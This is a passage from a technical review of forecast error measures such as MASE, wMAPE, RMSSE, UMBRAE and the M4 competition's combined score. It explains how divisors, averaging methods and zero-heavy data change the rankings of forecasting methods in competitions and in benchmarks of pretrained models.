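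wMAPE has related weaknesses. If sales collapse halfway through the test period, the total of the actual values shrinks and every error in the period counts for more, including those from before the collapse. One extremely large actual value has the opposite effect and can make all the other errors look negligible. A strong upward trend also lowers wMAPE, because the same error is a smaller share of a larger total. MASE handles a steady trend better, since the divisor depends on the size of the changes and not on the level.

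### Different divisors under one name

Published MASEs are often not comparable because their divisors differ:

- *The Complexity Router* (2026) scales the daily series of the M4 competition by changes over seven days, while the competition used changes over one day. The paper warns that its scores therefore cannot be compared with the competition's.
- *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) divides a model's MASE by the seasonal naive forecast's MASE and calls the result MASE too. On a single series, the past-data divisor cancels out, leaving the ratio of two MAEs from the test period.
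- *Time to Revist Exact Match* (2025) uses the name for a test of answers to questions about dates and durations. It divides a model's average error by the mean absolute deviation of the data set, so there is no naive forecast involved.

The choice of scaling can change the score considerably. On the yearly M4 series, ETS has a MASE of 3.25 under the usual definition, but dividing that by the seasonal naive forecast's MASE of 4.56 gives 0.71.

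### Forecasts of zero

The median is the best forecast under MASE, as it is under MAE, because the divisor is already fixed when the forecast is made. MASE therefore also favours forecasts of zero when most values are zero.

*How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) shows how uninformative MASE can then become. It tested pre-trained models on daily rainfall, with about 73% of days dry, and scored the median of each model's simulated outcomes. The median was zero on most days. Forecasting no rain every day would have given a mean MASE of 0.6398, the same as a model with 46 million parameters. The largest model was 35 times the size of the smallest, but on at least 97% of the test windows each larger model's MASE was identical to the smallest's.

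wMAPE has much the same problem. A forecast of zero always scores exactly 100% on it, as Q does on series C. For the earlier product that sells ten units in 40% of weeks, forecasting the mean gives a wMAPE of 120% over a long period. Over a single period, wMAPE is simply the absolute percentage error, and its best forecast can be even lower than the median.

AutoGluon describes both scaled and percentage measures as poorly suited to series with many zeros, and recommends MAE, RMSE or WAPE instead. Pooled WAPE avoids tiny divisors, but WAPE and MAE both favour forecasts of zero, unlike RMSE.

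### The M5 competition's weighted RMSSE

The organizers of the 2020 M5 competition chose squared errors for this reason. Teams forecast Walmart's daily unit sales for 28 days, and many of the series were mostly zeros. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) explains that absolute errors would have rewarded forecasts close to zero, whereas the aim was to forecast average sales. The organizers also wanted a measure they could compute for every series, which ruled out percentage errors and errors relative to a benchmark in the test period.

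For each series, with n past days, they computed

RMSSE = √( [(1/28) × Σ (y_t − f_t)²] / [(1/(n − 1)) × Σ (y_t − y_{t−1})²] )

The sum in the numerator covers the 28 test days, and the sum in the denominator covers the past days after the product's first nonzero sale. Earlier days are excluded because Walmart introduced many of the products partway through the data. If half the recorded days came before a product's launch, including them would roughly halve the denominator and raise the RMSSE by about 41%.

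The competition scored 42,840 series on 12 levels, from total sales across all stores down to 30,490 combinations of product and store. The overall score was

WRMSSE = Σ wᵢ × RMSSEᵢ

where

wᵢ = (1/12) × (dollar sales of series i) / (total dollar sales)

with sales taken from the last 28 days before the test period. Each level therefore has one twelfth of the weight. The organizers wanted to find methods that are accurate on the series that bring in the most revenue, and saw no obvious reason to favour one level. As a result, the single series for total sales counts as much as all 30,490 product-store series together, and the 24 series on the five most aggregated levels have 42% of the weight.

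Squared errors are meant to reward forecasting the mean, but this can fail for the slowest-selling products because the score takes a square root for each series before averaging. Suppose a product has a 1 in 28 chance of selling one unit on any day, and otherwise sells none. Over 28 days, forecasting the mean, 0.036, gives an expected RMSE of 0.156, while forecasting zero gives 0.147. Zero still scores better after the errors are divided by past changes. However, such products have little weight in WRMSSE, and faster-selling products are much less affected.

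A more serious doubt is whether the ranking would hold up on similar data. In *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021) randomly split the product-store series into two halves, ranked the submitted methods on each half, and computed the correlation between the two rankings, averaging the results over 76 splits. For the measures without dollar weights, they averaged the scores within each level, then across the 12 levels.

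| Measure | Top 5 methods | Top 50 methods |
|---|---|---|
| WRMSSE | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| RMSSE | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| MASE | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| sMAPE | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| WAPE | 0.83 | 0.88 |

They suspect that the divisors of MASE and RMSSE contribute to the instability, because they average over a history that may contain abrupt changes. But the divisors cannot be the whole explanation, because when they pooled all series and weighted them equally, keeping the same divisors, the correlations for both measures rose to 0.99 among the top 50 methods. Most of the instability therefore seems to come from giving so much weight to a few aggregated series.

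They point out that a stable ranking isn't necessarily useful, since ranking the methods alphabetically would be perfectly stable. They suggest MAE weighted by dollar sales as a reasonable alternative to WRMSSE, with a correlation of 0.66 among the top 50 methods. Its units are easier for a retailer to understand, but it shares MAE's weakness on slow-selling products.

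## Comparing with a benchmark and averaging the ratios

In *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error*, Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi argue that an error figure means little without a benchmark. They use the example of a published model of stock prices that had a MAPE of only 1.3%. The price moved by about 1.2% on an average day, so repeating the previous day's price would have been slightly more accurate.

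A relative measure divides a method's error by a benchmark method's error on the same test data. A ratio below 1 means the method had the smaller error. Unlike MASE, the ratio compares both methods over the same steps, so the best possible forecast of a random walk scores 1 against the naive forecast at every horizon.

A test on many series gives many ratios, which researchers then have to average.

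### Arithmetic and geometric means

Suppose a method has half the benchmark's MAE on one series and twice the benchmark's MAE on another. The arithmetic mean of the ratios, ½ and 2, is 1.25, so the benchmark seems better. If the two methods swap roles, the ratios become 2 and ½ and their mean is still 1.25, so the original benchmark now seems worse. The geometric mean, √(½ × 2), is 1 in both cases.

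If aᵢ is the method's error on series i and bᵢ the benchmark's, then

geometric mean of aᵢ/bᵢ = (geometric mean of aᵢ) / (geometric mean of bᵢ)

The denominator is the same for every method, so changing the benchmark multiplies every score by the same factor and doesn't change their order. Forecasters usually credit this result to Fleming and Wallace's 1986 article *How not to lie with statistics*, which is about summarizing the results of computer benchmarks.

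On series A, B and C, the ratios of P's MAE to Q's are 0.83, 1.5 and 1. Their geometric mean is 1.08, which puts Q ahead. Dividing both methods' MAEs by those of a third method gives the following averages:

| Third method's MAE on A, B, C | P: arithmetic | Q: arithmetic | P: geometric | Q: geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 10, 1 | 0.833 | 0.817 | 0.825 | 0.766 |
| 20, 10, 1.67 | 0.817 | 0.817 | 0.750 | 0.696 |
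| 10, 10, 1 | 1.333 | 1.417 | 1.120 | 1.040 |

By the arithmetic mean, Q wins with the first benchmark, the two methods tie with the second, and P wins with the third. P's geometric mean is 1.08 times Q's in every row.

On real data, the choice between the arithmetic and geometric mean can move a method from first place to last. Chen and colleagues scored 22 methods on the first six steps of the M3 series, dividing each absolute error by the naive forecast's error at the same step. The arithmetic mean of these ratios ranked the naive forecast first, with a score of 1, and gave the Theta method 2.06. The geometric mean ranked the naive forecast last and Theta first, at 0.72. The arithmetic mean was high because the naive forecast was sometimes almost exactly right, and dividing by its tiny errors produced a few enormous ratios.

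The arithmetic mean is sometimes the right choice, however. If the benchmark's MAE is 10 on both series, a method with ratios of ½ and 2 has MAEs of 5 and 20. Its total error is 25 against the benchmark's 20, so the arithmetic mean of the ratios, 1.25, is exactly right if every unit of error matters equally. The geometric mean treats halving the error on one series as cancelling out doubling it on another, however large the errors are. It is useful for measuring typical proportional improvement, but it can favour a method that increases the total error.

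### The average relative MAE

Manufacturers often let planners adjust the forecasts that software produces. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, tested whether this helped at a European maker of household and personal care products. They had 6,882 one-month-ahead forecasts for 412 products. Planners had adjusted 4,779 of these forecasts. About 71% of the adjustments were upward.

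For each product, they divided the MAE of the adjusted forecasts by the MAE of the original ones. With rᵢ as that ratio and nᵢ as the number of forecasts for product i, their measure is

average relative MAE = exp((n₁ ln r₁ + … + n_m ln r_m) / (n₁ + … + n_m))

This is a geometric mean that gives products with more forecasts more weight. They compared it with older measures on the adjusted forecasts:

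| Before → after adjustment | All | Upward | Downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 47.9% → 56.9% | 38.9% → 61.5% | 70.5% → 45.1% |
| Median absolute percentage error | 25.0% → 20.0% | 25.5% → 20.7% | 23.9% → 17.3% |
| MASE | 0.96 → 0.90 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.70 |
| Average relative MAE | 1 → 0.90 | 1 → 0.96 | 1 → 0.71 |

The planners made the forecasts worse according to MAPE, but they cut the error by 10% according to the average relative MAE, mostly through downward adjustments. MAPE penalizes upward adjustments heavily because they tend to do the most harm when demand turns out to be low, and dividing by a low actual value makes the percentage error larger.

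Davydenko and Fildes also criticize MASE, both for the problem of small divisors and because, as an arithmetic mean of ratios, it overrates the benchmark. The second objection matters only if you read a MASE of 1 as equal performance, which is unsafe anyway. On the planners' data, MASE and the average relative MAE both show that adjustments helped overall, and they differ only slightly on the upward adjustments.

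The ratio should compare average errors over a series rather than single errors. To show why, Davydenko and Fildes simulated two methods whose errors have the same variance, one with normally distributed errors and one with errors that are usually smaller but occasionally very large. The ratio of the RMSEs is 1, and the ratio of the MAEs is about 0.80. The geometric mean of the ratios of single errors (GMRAE) is 0.69, which makes the second method look much better. The average relative MAE equals GMRAE if each series has only one forecast, but in their experiments the resulting bias was negligible with five or more forecasts per series.

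The later chapter *Forecast Error Measures* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2016) recommends discarding the highest and lowest 5% of the weighted log ratios if these are not normally distributed. Trimming log ratios is safer than trimming percentage errors, whose distribution is so skewed that cutting both ends shifts the average. Davydenko and Fildes then test whether the log ratios are centred on zero with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses ranks and assumes a symmetric distribution. The improvement was significant at the 1% level for all adjustments together and at the 5% level for upward adjustments alone.

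The same formula works with squared errors. The ratio of two RMSEs is the square root of the ratio of two MSEs, so a geometric mean ranks methods identically with either ratio, provided both are computed from the same errors.

For a cumulative version, accumulate each method's errors up to step h, then take the ratio on each series and average. For P relative to Q, this gives:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
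|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of cMAE on A | infinite | 1.5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Ratio of cMAE on B | infinite | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Ratio of cMAE on C | infinite | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | infinite | 1.44 | 1.55 | 1.08 |

Q has zero error at step 1 on all three series, so the ratio to Q is undefined there. The first few points of such a curve can also be very unstable.

### UMBRAE, a bounded ratio

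Chen and colleagues deal with near-zero benchmark errors by adding the method's own error to the denominator. With e as the method's error and b as the benchmark's at the same step, each term is

|e| / (|e| + |b|)

It is 0 for a perfect forecast, ½ for a tie, and at most 1. If both errors are zero, they set the term to ½. They average the terms and convert the average m back into a ratio:

UMBRAE = m / (1 − m)

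UMBRAE stands for unscaled mean bounded relative absolute error. In one test, spoiling a single forecast out of ten raised RMSE to about 36 times its original value and MAE to about 15 times, but changed UMBRAE much less. On the M3 data, UMBRAE's ranking of the methods correlated at 0.995 with GMRAE's and at 0.990 with the average relative MAE's. UMBRAE also required no trimming and no exclusion of zero errors.

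The bound creates a problem similar to sMAPE's at zero. When the benchmark is exactly right, any miss scores 1, whether it is 10 units or 1,000. On series A, P's terms relative to Q are 1, 0.5, 0.43 and 0.4. They average 0.58, so UMBRAE is 1.39, even though P's MAE is 17% lower than Q's. Over all three series, UMBRAE is 1.72, compared with an average relative MAE of 1.08. Most of the difference comes from five steps where Q is exactly right.

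Unlike the geometric mean of the ratios, UMBRAE can also rank methods differently depending on the benchmark. Suppose method X has errors of 1 and 10, and method Y has errors of 4 and 4. If the benchmark's error is 1 both times, X has the lower UMBRAE (2.38 against 4). If the benchmark's error is 10 both times, Y has the lower UMBRAE (0.40 against 0.42). Chen and colleagues recommend a competitive benchmark, so that most terms lie near ½, where the measure is most sensitive. This is good advice, but the person running the test still has to choose the benchmark.

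### The M4 competition's combined score

The M4 competition of 2018 ranked methods on 100,000 series by an overall weighted average (OWA) of two relative measures:

OWA = ½ × (sMAPE / sMAPE of Naive 2 + MASE / MASE of Naive 2)

Naive 2 is a naive forecast adjusted for seasonality. The organizers combined two measures because forecasters did not agree on which was better, and they divided by the benchmark because sMAPE and MASE have different scales. Smyl's winning method had an sMAPE of 11.37% against 13.56% for Naive 2, and a MASE of 1.536 against 1.912. The two ratios are 0.839 and 0.803, and their average, the OWA, is 0.821.

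The organizers averaged each measure over all the series before dividing, so a single series on which Naive 2 was almost perfect could not produce a huge ratio. Series with a high sMAPE or MASE still had the most influence.

The choice of benchmark also determines the relative weight of the two measures. With Naive 2, lowering sMAPE by one percentage point improves the average ratio as much as lowering MASE by 0.14. Another benchmark could change these weights and reverse a close ranking. The geometric mean of the two ratios would have prevented such a reversal. The best forecast for sMAPE can also differ from the best forecast for MASE. In *fev-bench*, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) warn that combining conflicting measures within one task makes the objective ambiguous.

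### Benchmarks of pretrained forecasting models

A pretrained forecasting model learns from a large number of series and then forecasts new ones without further training. To compare such models, researchers run them on dozens of data sets from different fields and average the ratios. Here "benchmark" usually means the whole collection of data sets, and the method in the denominator is called the baseline. The three collections below all use the seasonal naive forecast as the baseline.

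Salesforce's GIFT-Eval benchmark has 97 test cases, each a combination of data set, sampling frequency and horizon. *GIFT-EVAL* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) reported MAPE and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends absolute error to probability distributions. It divided both by the baseline's score and also averaged each model's CRPS rank. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (Wen, Gifford and colleagues, 2026) describes the current rules, which replace MAPE with MASE. Evaluators average a model's errors within each case, divide by the baseline's average, and take the geometric mean of these ratios over the 97 cases. They take the arithmetic mean of the ranks.

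The baseline's score still affects the ranks. In July 2025, according to the update log of Salesforce AI Research's *GIFT-EVAL*, the maintainers corrected the scores of the two naive forecasts, and a few models near the bottom of the leaderboard moved by one or two places. New baseline scores cannot reorder the other models' geometric means. The models probably moved because the naive forecasts are ranked too, so a weak model loses a rank wherever one of them overtakes it.

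The collection fev-bench has 100 tasks from 96 data sets. For each task, Shchur and colleagues divide the model's average error by the baseline's and limit the ratio to between 0.01 and 100. The skill score is

skill = 1 − geometric mean of the limited ratios

so a skill score of 30% means an error 30% below the baseline's on a typical task. They also report a win rate, the chance that a model beats another randomly chosen model on a randomly chosen task, with ties counting as half a win. Some of their results for MASE are:

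| Model | Win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 87.2% | 35.5% |
| TiRex (pretrained) | 77.0% | 30.0% |
| TimesFM-2.5 (pretrained) | 76.1% | 30.2% |
| Ensemble of statistical methods | 47.7% | 16.4% |
| TFT (neural network trained on each task) | 45.7% | 20.5% |
| Seasonal naive | 20.0% | 0% |

TFT wins less often than the statistical ensemble but has the higher skill score, so it must gain more when it does well or lose less when it does badly. The ensemble failed on four tasks, so it received the baseline's score on them, but this lowers its skill score by less than one percentage point if those tasks were typical.

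If a pretrained model was trained on a task's data, Shchur and colleagues replace its result with that of an older model, Chronos-Bolt. They did this on 10 tasks for TimesFM-2.5 and 28 for Moirai-2.0. This removes the reward for training on the test data, but it also moves the affected scores in the table towards Chronos-Bolt's. Dropping 10 affected tasks and leaving out Moirai-2.0 instead did not change the ranking.

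TIME is a collection of 50 data sets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, and it has 98 tasks. For the overall ranking, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) take the geometric mean of the ratios over these tasks. To study particular kinds of data, such as series with a strong trend, they instead compute a ratio for each series and average those. They found that the two methods gave different rankings, and they leave open which is better.

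Each approach averages over a different unit:

| Measure or collection | What one ratio compares | How the ratios are averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Average relative MAE | Errors on one series | Geometric mean, weighted by number of forecasts |
| UMBRAE | Two errors at one step | Arithmetic mean of bounded terms, then converted |
| M4 OWA | Average scores over all series | Arithmetic mean of two ratios |
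| GIFT-Eval | Average scores on one of 97 cases | Geometric mean |
| fev-bench | Average scores on one of 100 tasks | Geometric mean of limited ratios |
| TIME | Average scores on one of 98 tasks, or on one series | Geometric mean |

The winner can depend on whether the ratio is computed for each task or for each series. If series A, B and C form one task, the ratio of P's MAE to Q's is 0.93, so P wins. If the ratio is computed for each series, the geometric mean of the three ratios is 1.08, so Q wins. Q also wins on the single task if MASE replaces MAE, because with past naive errors of 25, 10 and 1 the ratio is 1.02. Counting each task once also reduces the influence of large data sets. The 48,000 monthly series from the M4 competition make up one GIFT-Eval case, which has the same weight as a case containing only a few series.

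### Near-zero ratios and weak baselines

A geometric mean is less sensitive than an arithmetic mean to very large ratios, but it is sensitive to ratios close to zero. If a method forecasts one series perfectly, its average relative MAE is zero even if it does badly on every other series. fev-bench prevents this by setting a lower limit of 0.01 on each ratio. With 100 tasks, a perfect result on one task can then lower the average by at most 4.5% compared with tying the baseline on that task. With three tasks, it could lower the average by 78%. If any ratio is replaced by a limit, the ranking can again depend on the baseline.

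A baseline that forecasts some data badly makes every model look good on that data. In TIME, most models beat the seasonal naive forecast by more on non-stationary series, whose level or other properties shift over time, than on stationary ones. Qiao and colleagues say this is because the baseline cannot adapt. A lower ratio on non-stationary series therefore does not show that the models forecast those series more accurately.

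Under a geometric mean, a weak baseline does not affect how models rank on a given set of series. The baseline therefore cannot explain why TIME's rankings differ between stationary and non-stationary series. Chronos-2 ranked first on the stationary series and TimesFM-2.5 on the non-stationary ones, while Toto ranked sixth on the former and third on the latter.

### How much a small lead means

With only a few units, chance can decide which method has the lower average. The bootstrap, a resampling method, helps estimate how much the result depends on chance. In the worked example, each resample draws three series at random from A, B and C, allowing repeats, and recomputes the geometric mean of the P to Q ratios. Of the 27 equally likely draws, Q does better in 19, P does better in 7 and they tie in one. Q's 8% lead is therefore weak evidence that it would also do better on similar series.

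Shchur and colleagues do the same with their 100 tasks. They draw 100 tasks with replacement, compare two models on them, and repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results forms a confidence interval. Each draw uses the same tasks for both models, so a draw with many hard tasks does not put either at a disadvantage. On their measure for probability forecasts, Chronos-2 was clearly ahead of the other models, but the results for TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 overlapped too much to say which was second.

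Wen and colleagues used a paired bootstrap on GIFT-Eval to compare their own model, a standard neural network design, with three leading models, Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and Timer-S1. Every 95% interval for the ratio of the scores included 1. The models' order on the leaderboard could therefore change with a different selection of data, though this does not prove that they are equally good.

Resampling test cases assumes that they are independent, which is doubtful for GIFT-Eval. Its 97 cases come from 55 combinations of data set and frequency, so 42 of them reuse data at a longer horizon. A model that suits one of these data sets will probably do well at all its horizons, so counting each horizon as separate evidence makes the intervals too narrow. Resampling whole data sets, with all their horizons, would be safer. Wider intervals would strengthen Wen and colleagues' finding that the leading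 models cannot be distinguished, but they could undermine a claim that one model is better. Shchur and colleagues avoid much of this dependence by not repeating a data set at several horizons.

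## Whether the choice of measure changes the winner, and what is recommended

P beats Q on some measures and loses on others, but we can't tell from three invented series how often this happens in real tests.

### Evidence of agreement

In *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, Koutsandreas and colleagues found small discrepancies between measures overall, especially between those of the same kind (percentage, relative or scaled). Hewamalage and colleagues, citing the same work, add that in large samples a wide variety of measures agree on which methods are most consistently the best.

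The study focuses on average ranks, some of which must agree for arithmetic reasons. On a single series, MASE, wMAPE and the relative MAE are each the MAE divided by a number that is the same for every method, so all four measures rank the methods identically. Their average ranks over many series are therefore also identical. For instance, P and Q tie at a mean rank of 1.5 under MAE, MASE and wMAPE, although P has the lower mean MAE and Q the lower mean MASE. Average ranks remove differences in scale, one of the main reasons mean scores disagree.

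Mean scores can agree well too. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, compared 25 methods on the monthly spending of 1,887 business customers of an online marketplace for technical field work. They forecast six months ahead from up to eight origins per customer. Across the 25 methods, the rank correlation between mean RMSSE and mean MASE is 0.90. These are some of the methods:

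| Method | Mean RMSSE | Rank | Mean MASE | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR (neural network) | 0.806 | 1 | 0.932 | 4 |
| TimesFM 2.5 (pretrained) | 0.831 | 3 | 0.926 | 1 |
| TSB | 0.865 | 9 | 1.009 | 14 |
| Median-12 | 0.868 | 11 | 0.979 | 8 |
| Croston | 0.876 | 13 | 1.031 | 17 |
| Chronos-Bolt (pretrained) | 0.880 | 15 | 0.980 | 9 |
| Prophet | 1.231 | 25 | 1.426 | 25 |

The winner changes with the measure, but TimesFM's lead over DeepAR on MASE is less than 1%. The larger changes in rank are mostly as expected, given the forecasts each measure rewards. TSB and Croston's method, which estimate average demand, drop four or five places when absolute errors replace squared ones, while Median-12, which is based on the median of the last twelve months, rises three.

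In the same test, the choice between forecasting totals and forecasting individual customers affected the rankings far more than the measure did. The company's own method, which takes last year's value for the same month and adjusts it for recent momentum, ranked second of 19 methods for the total across all customers but 17th for individual customers. On monthly totals from the M5 sales data, a similar method ranked first of seven for the whole market and last for individual products in individual stores. Replacing RMSSE with MASE changed none of the M5 placements.

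The averaging method could also reverse a comparison. LightGBM's mean RMSSE was 17% lower than the company method's, but its pooled absolute errors were significantly larger. Presumably it did badly on some large accounts, which count for more when the errors are pooled.

### A simulation with positive series

*Foundation or Formula?* contains what looks like a clear case of disagreement between measures. It compares TimesFM-3 with five classical methods on simulated series, which the model cannot have seen in training. Nine processes each generated 200 series at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 values), for a total of 7,200 series. Every method forecast the next 12 values. The processes include stable fluctuation, seasonal patterns, a sudden change of level, growth that levels off, and intermittent demand. Eight of the nine produce values that stay well above zero.

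According to the study, MAPE reorders the methods on one of the seasonal processes. MAPE puts the seasonal naive forecast first, while MASE puts AutoARIMA, an automated version of the ARIMA model, first at every length from 48 values up. The study blames MAPE's unequal treatment of over- and under-forecasts. But its MAPE figures appear to cover all four lengths together, whereas its MASE figures are for one length at a time. Averaging MASE over the four lengths as well removes the disagreement:

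| | Seasonal naive | TimesFM-3 | AutoARIMA | Combination | AutoETS | Theta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE, all lengths | 2.36% | 2.80% | 2.86% | 4.54% | 4.99% | 7.47% |
| MASE, all lengths | 1.03 | 1.23 | 1.27 | 2.00 | 2.20 | 3.29 |
| MASE, 200 values | 1.05 | 1.16 | 0.89 | 1.70 | 1.09 | 4.16 |

The first two rows have the same order. AutoARIMA loses its lead in the second row because of the shortest series, where it had a MASE of 2.28. Those series contain only two yearly cycles, and AutoARIMA never chose a seasonal model for them.

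MAPE and MASE rank all six methods identically on five of the other seven positive processes. On the sixth, third and fourth place swap. On the seventh, a drifting series that is hard for every method, TimesFM-3 leads on MAPE and the combination leads on MASE, each by less than 2% over the other. In the simulation, then, MAPE and MASE nearly always agreed on series far from zero.

### A simulation with many zeros

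On the intermittent process, each period has a 30% chance of some demand, averaging five units when it occurs. Every series contains a zero, so MAPE is undefined on all 800 of them. The three measures that remain give three different pictures. These are the scores for series of 200 values:

| | Seasonal naive | Theta | AutoETS | AutoARIMA | Combination | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sMAPE | 86.0% | 170.0% | 169.2% | 169.3% | 169.2% | 198.6% |
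| MASE | 1.005 | 0.943 | 0.939 | 0.939 | 0.940 | 0.694 |
| RMSSE | 0.923 | 0.718 | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.797 |

TimesFM-3 ranks last on sMAPE, first on MASE and second to last on RMSSE. Because the process has no season, the seasonal naive forecast repeats the last value, which is zero about 70% of the time. When the forecast is exactly zero, its sMAPE is 0% in every period without demand. TimesFM-3's forecasts tend to be close to zero but not exactly zero, so they score 200% in those periods and not much less in periods with demand.

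A forecast of exactly zero in every period would have an expected sMAPE of 60%, because it scores 200% in the 30% of periods with demand and 0% in the rest. Rounding TimesFM-3's small forecasts down to zero would therefore move it from last place to first on sMAPE, even though the forecasts would change too little for a stock manager to notice.

TimesFM-3's first place on MASE is no sign of skill either, because forecasting zero throughout had a lower MASE at all four lengths. When the researchers took the mean of the same model's nine predicted quantiles instead of the median, its RMSSE fell to between 0.694 and 0.760, level with the best methods, but its MASE rose to between 0.915 and 1.002.

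Even with a single measure, the winner on such data can depend on how the scores are summarized. TimesFM-3 had a much lower mean MASE than the naive forecast, but TimesFM-3 was slightly less accurate on 65% to 72% of the series. The naive forecast is hard to beat when it repeats a zero, but very inaccurate when it repeats a large sale.

### sMAPE on real data

*Foundation or Formula?* also scored 26 forecasting set-ups on 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, which excluded intermittent data. The rank correlation between sMAPE and MASE is 0.93. Both measures rank the same M4 entry first and place the same four entries in the top four. Another entry moves the most, dropping from eighth on sMAPE to 15th on MASE, but only 0.15 percentage points of sMAPE separate eighth place from 15th.

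The counterexample is the San Francisco traffic data, where sMAPE and Suilin's modified version ranked three methods differently.

### When to expect disagreement

The findings are consistent once we account for the type of data. Measures disagree most when many values lie near zero, because percentages are unstable there. They also disagree when outcomes are skewed, because the mean and median forecasts then differ. In the simulation, switching TimesFM-3 from the median to the mean of its quantiles changed its error by at most 0.01 on seven of the nine processes. The error changed more on the process with a sudden change of level, and much more on the intermittent one.

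In small tests, measures can disagree by chance about which forecast is best, as Armstrong and Collopy's subsamples showed. Adding more series reduces chance disagreement but cannot remove disagreement that comes from the measures themselves. For example, MASE and RMSSE favour different forecasts on intermittent series, and more such series would only make that more certain. The agreement that Koutsandreas and colleagues found in large samples is reassuring for ordinary business and economic series, but it should not be extended to spare parts.

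Researchers also disagree about whether to score one set of forecasts with several measures, and Hewamalage and colleagues set out both sides. Petropoulos and Kolassa object that each measure has a different best forecast. But Fry and Lichtendahl score the same forecasts with many measures in a business setting, and Bermúdez and colleagues got better results from fitting exponential smoothing to a mix of MAPE, RMSE and MAE than to just one of them, even when they judged the forecasts by a single measure. Hewamalage and colleagues regard a second measure as a sanity check. This seems right, provided that someone investigates any disagreement between the measures instead of just averaging the scores. If a method leads on MASE but not on RMSSE, its mean error will often show why.

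### Recommendations by type of data

Hewamalage and colleagues conclude that no measure works for every series, and advise choosing one that remains valid given the features of the data. The table follows their guidelines for the cases they cover and relies on the evidence in the earlier sections for the rest.

| Data | Suitable | Unsuitable | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series on one scale, in a unit that matters | MAE, RMSE | MAPE, sMAPE | Each unit of error should count the same, whatever the actual value. |
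| Positive series on different scales | MASE, RMSSE, average relative MAE | Pooled MAE or RMSE | The series with the largest values would decide the result. |
| Strong seasonal pattern | MASE with a seasonal divisor, wMAPE | MAPE | Dividing by each actual value shrinks errors at peaks and inflates them in troughs. |
| Series that cross zero | MAE or RMSE on one scale, otherwise MASE or RMSSE | MAPE, sMAPE, wMAPE | Percentages need a meaningful zero and values well away from it. |
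| Intermittent counts | RMSE or RMSSE, with the mean error | MAPE, sMAPE, MAE, MASE, wMAPE | A forecast of zero can have the lowest absolute error. |
| Strong trend | MAE or RMSE on one scale, MASE or RMSSE if the trend is steady | Errors divided by the historical mean | The past level is too low, or too high, for the test period. |
| Level shift at or after the origin | Relative MAE over the test period | MASE, RMSSE | Past changes may be a poor guide to the size of errors after the shift. |
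| Outliers that should not decide the result | MAE, median of the series' scores | RMSE | Squaring lets a few errors dominate. |

Some of this advice has drawbacks. For example, a median can hide real failures. Hewamalage and colleagues report Svetunkov's suggestion to summarize the same errors in several ways, so that a large gap between the mean and the median serves as a warning.

For series on different scales, they consider it more robust to rank the methods on each series by MAE or RMSE than to scale the errors, because ranking needs no divisor that could go wrong. However, ranking discards the size of the differences. Forecasters have not always followed the advice on scale. Armstrong and Collopy recount a survey of 145 forecasting experts in which RMSE was practitioners' most popular choice for drawing general conclusions about methods, and academics preferred it even more strongly.

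Trends are the most debatable case. Chen and his co-authors, who proposed UMBRAE, object to using a single divisor for a whole series because they think each error should be judged against the level of the series at that time. Suppose sales grow from 100 to 1,000 and every forecast is 10% too low. The errors grow from 10 to 100 units, so the last one counts ten times as much as the first in MAE and MASE. This weighting is a fault if the user cares about growth rates, but correct if each missing unit matters equally.

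Hewamalage and colleagues warn that log measures greatly reduce the impact of errors on series with exponential growth. *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* recommends the log ratio for data whose scatter grows with their level. Both are right about the logarithm's effect, which in this example is to give all the errors equal weight, but they disagree about whether that is desirable.

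Later work supports the advice on intermittent counts. In the simulation, forecasts close to zero scored well on absolute error, and the methods designed for intermittent demand did better on RMSSE.

Many collections contain several types of series. Islam and Mohammed grouped customers by how often they bought and how much the amounts varied, using only data from before each forecast origin. The best method by RMSSE was N-HiTS for customers with smooth demand and DeepAR for those whose amounts varied widely. IMAPA, a method made for intermittent demand, was best for customers who bought irregularly but in similar amounts. Scoring each type separately also lets the evaluator use a suitable measure for each.

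The audience matters as well. MASE is hard to explain to a manager because it compares the forecasts' errors with those of another method in another period. A wMAPE of 15% is much easier to understand, and using it does little harm for products with steady sales.

### The remaining case for sMAPE

The M3 and M4 competitions reported sMAPE, so a researcher with a new method needs it for comparison with their published results. However, the comparison is fair only on exactly the same series. On the sample of 1,000 M4 series, the entries' combined scores differed from their published monthly values by up to 0.03, which is as large as the gaps between entries. Hyndman replied that anyone can rescore the archived M3 forecasts with another measure, and this is also true of M4. *Foundation or Formula?* reproduced the published results for all 48,000 monthly series from the downloaded M4 forecasts.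 When rescoring with another measure, sMAPE is still worth including to check that the data and code match the original.

sMAPE is also harmless for strictly positive data far from zero, as its agreement with MASE on M4 suggests. It has the advantage over MAPE that one very low actual value cannot produce an enormous score. But where no such values exist, Kolassa's verdict of "unnecessary" applies, and MAPE is easier to explain.

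The best argument for sMAPE is probably its upper limit, which keeps diverging forecasts from ruining an average, as in NeuroBench. But the average also hides these failures. A method that is exact 95% of the time and diverges the other 5% has an sMAPE of 10%, the same as a method that is always about 10% too high. Most users would accept only the second. It is more informative to report the share of failed forecasts separately, and to replace them with a simple benchmark's forecasts before computing the error, as fev-bench does for models that fail on a task.

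### Judging forecasts by the cost of decisions

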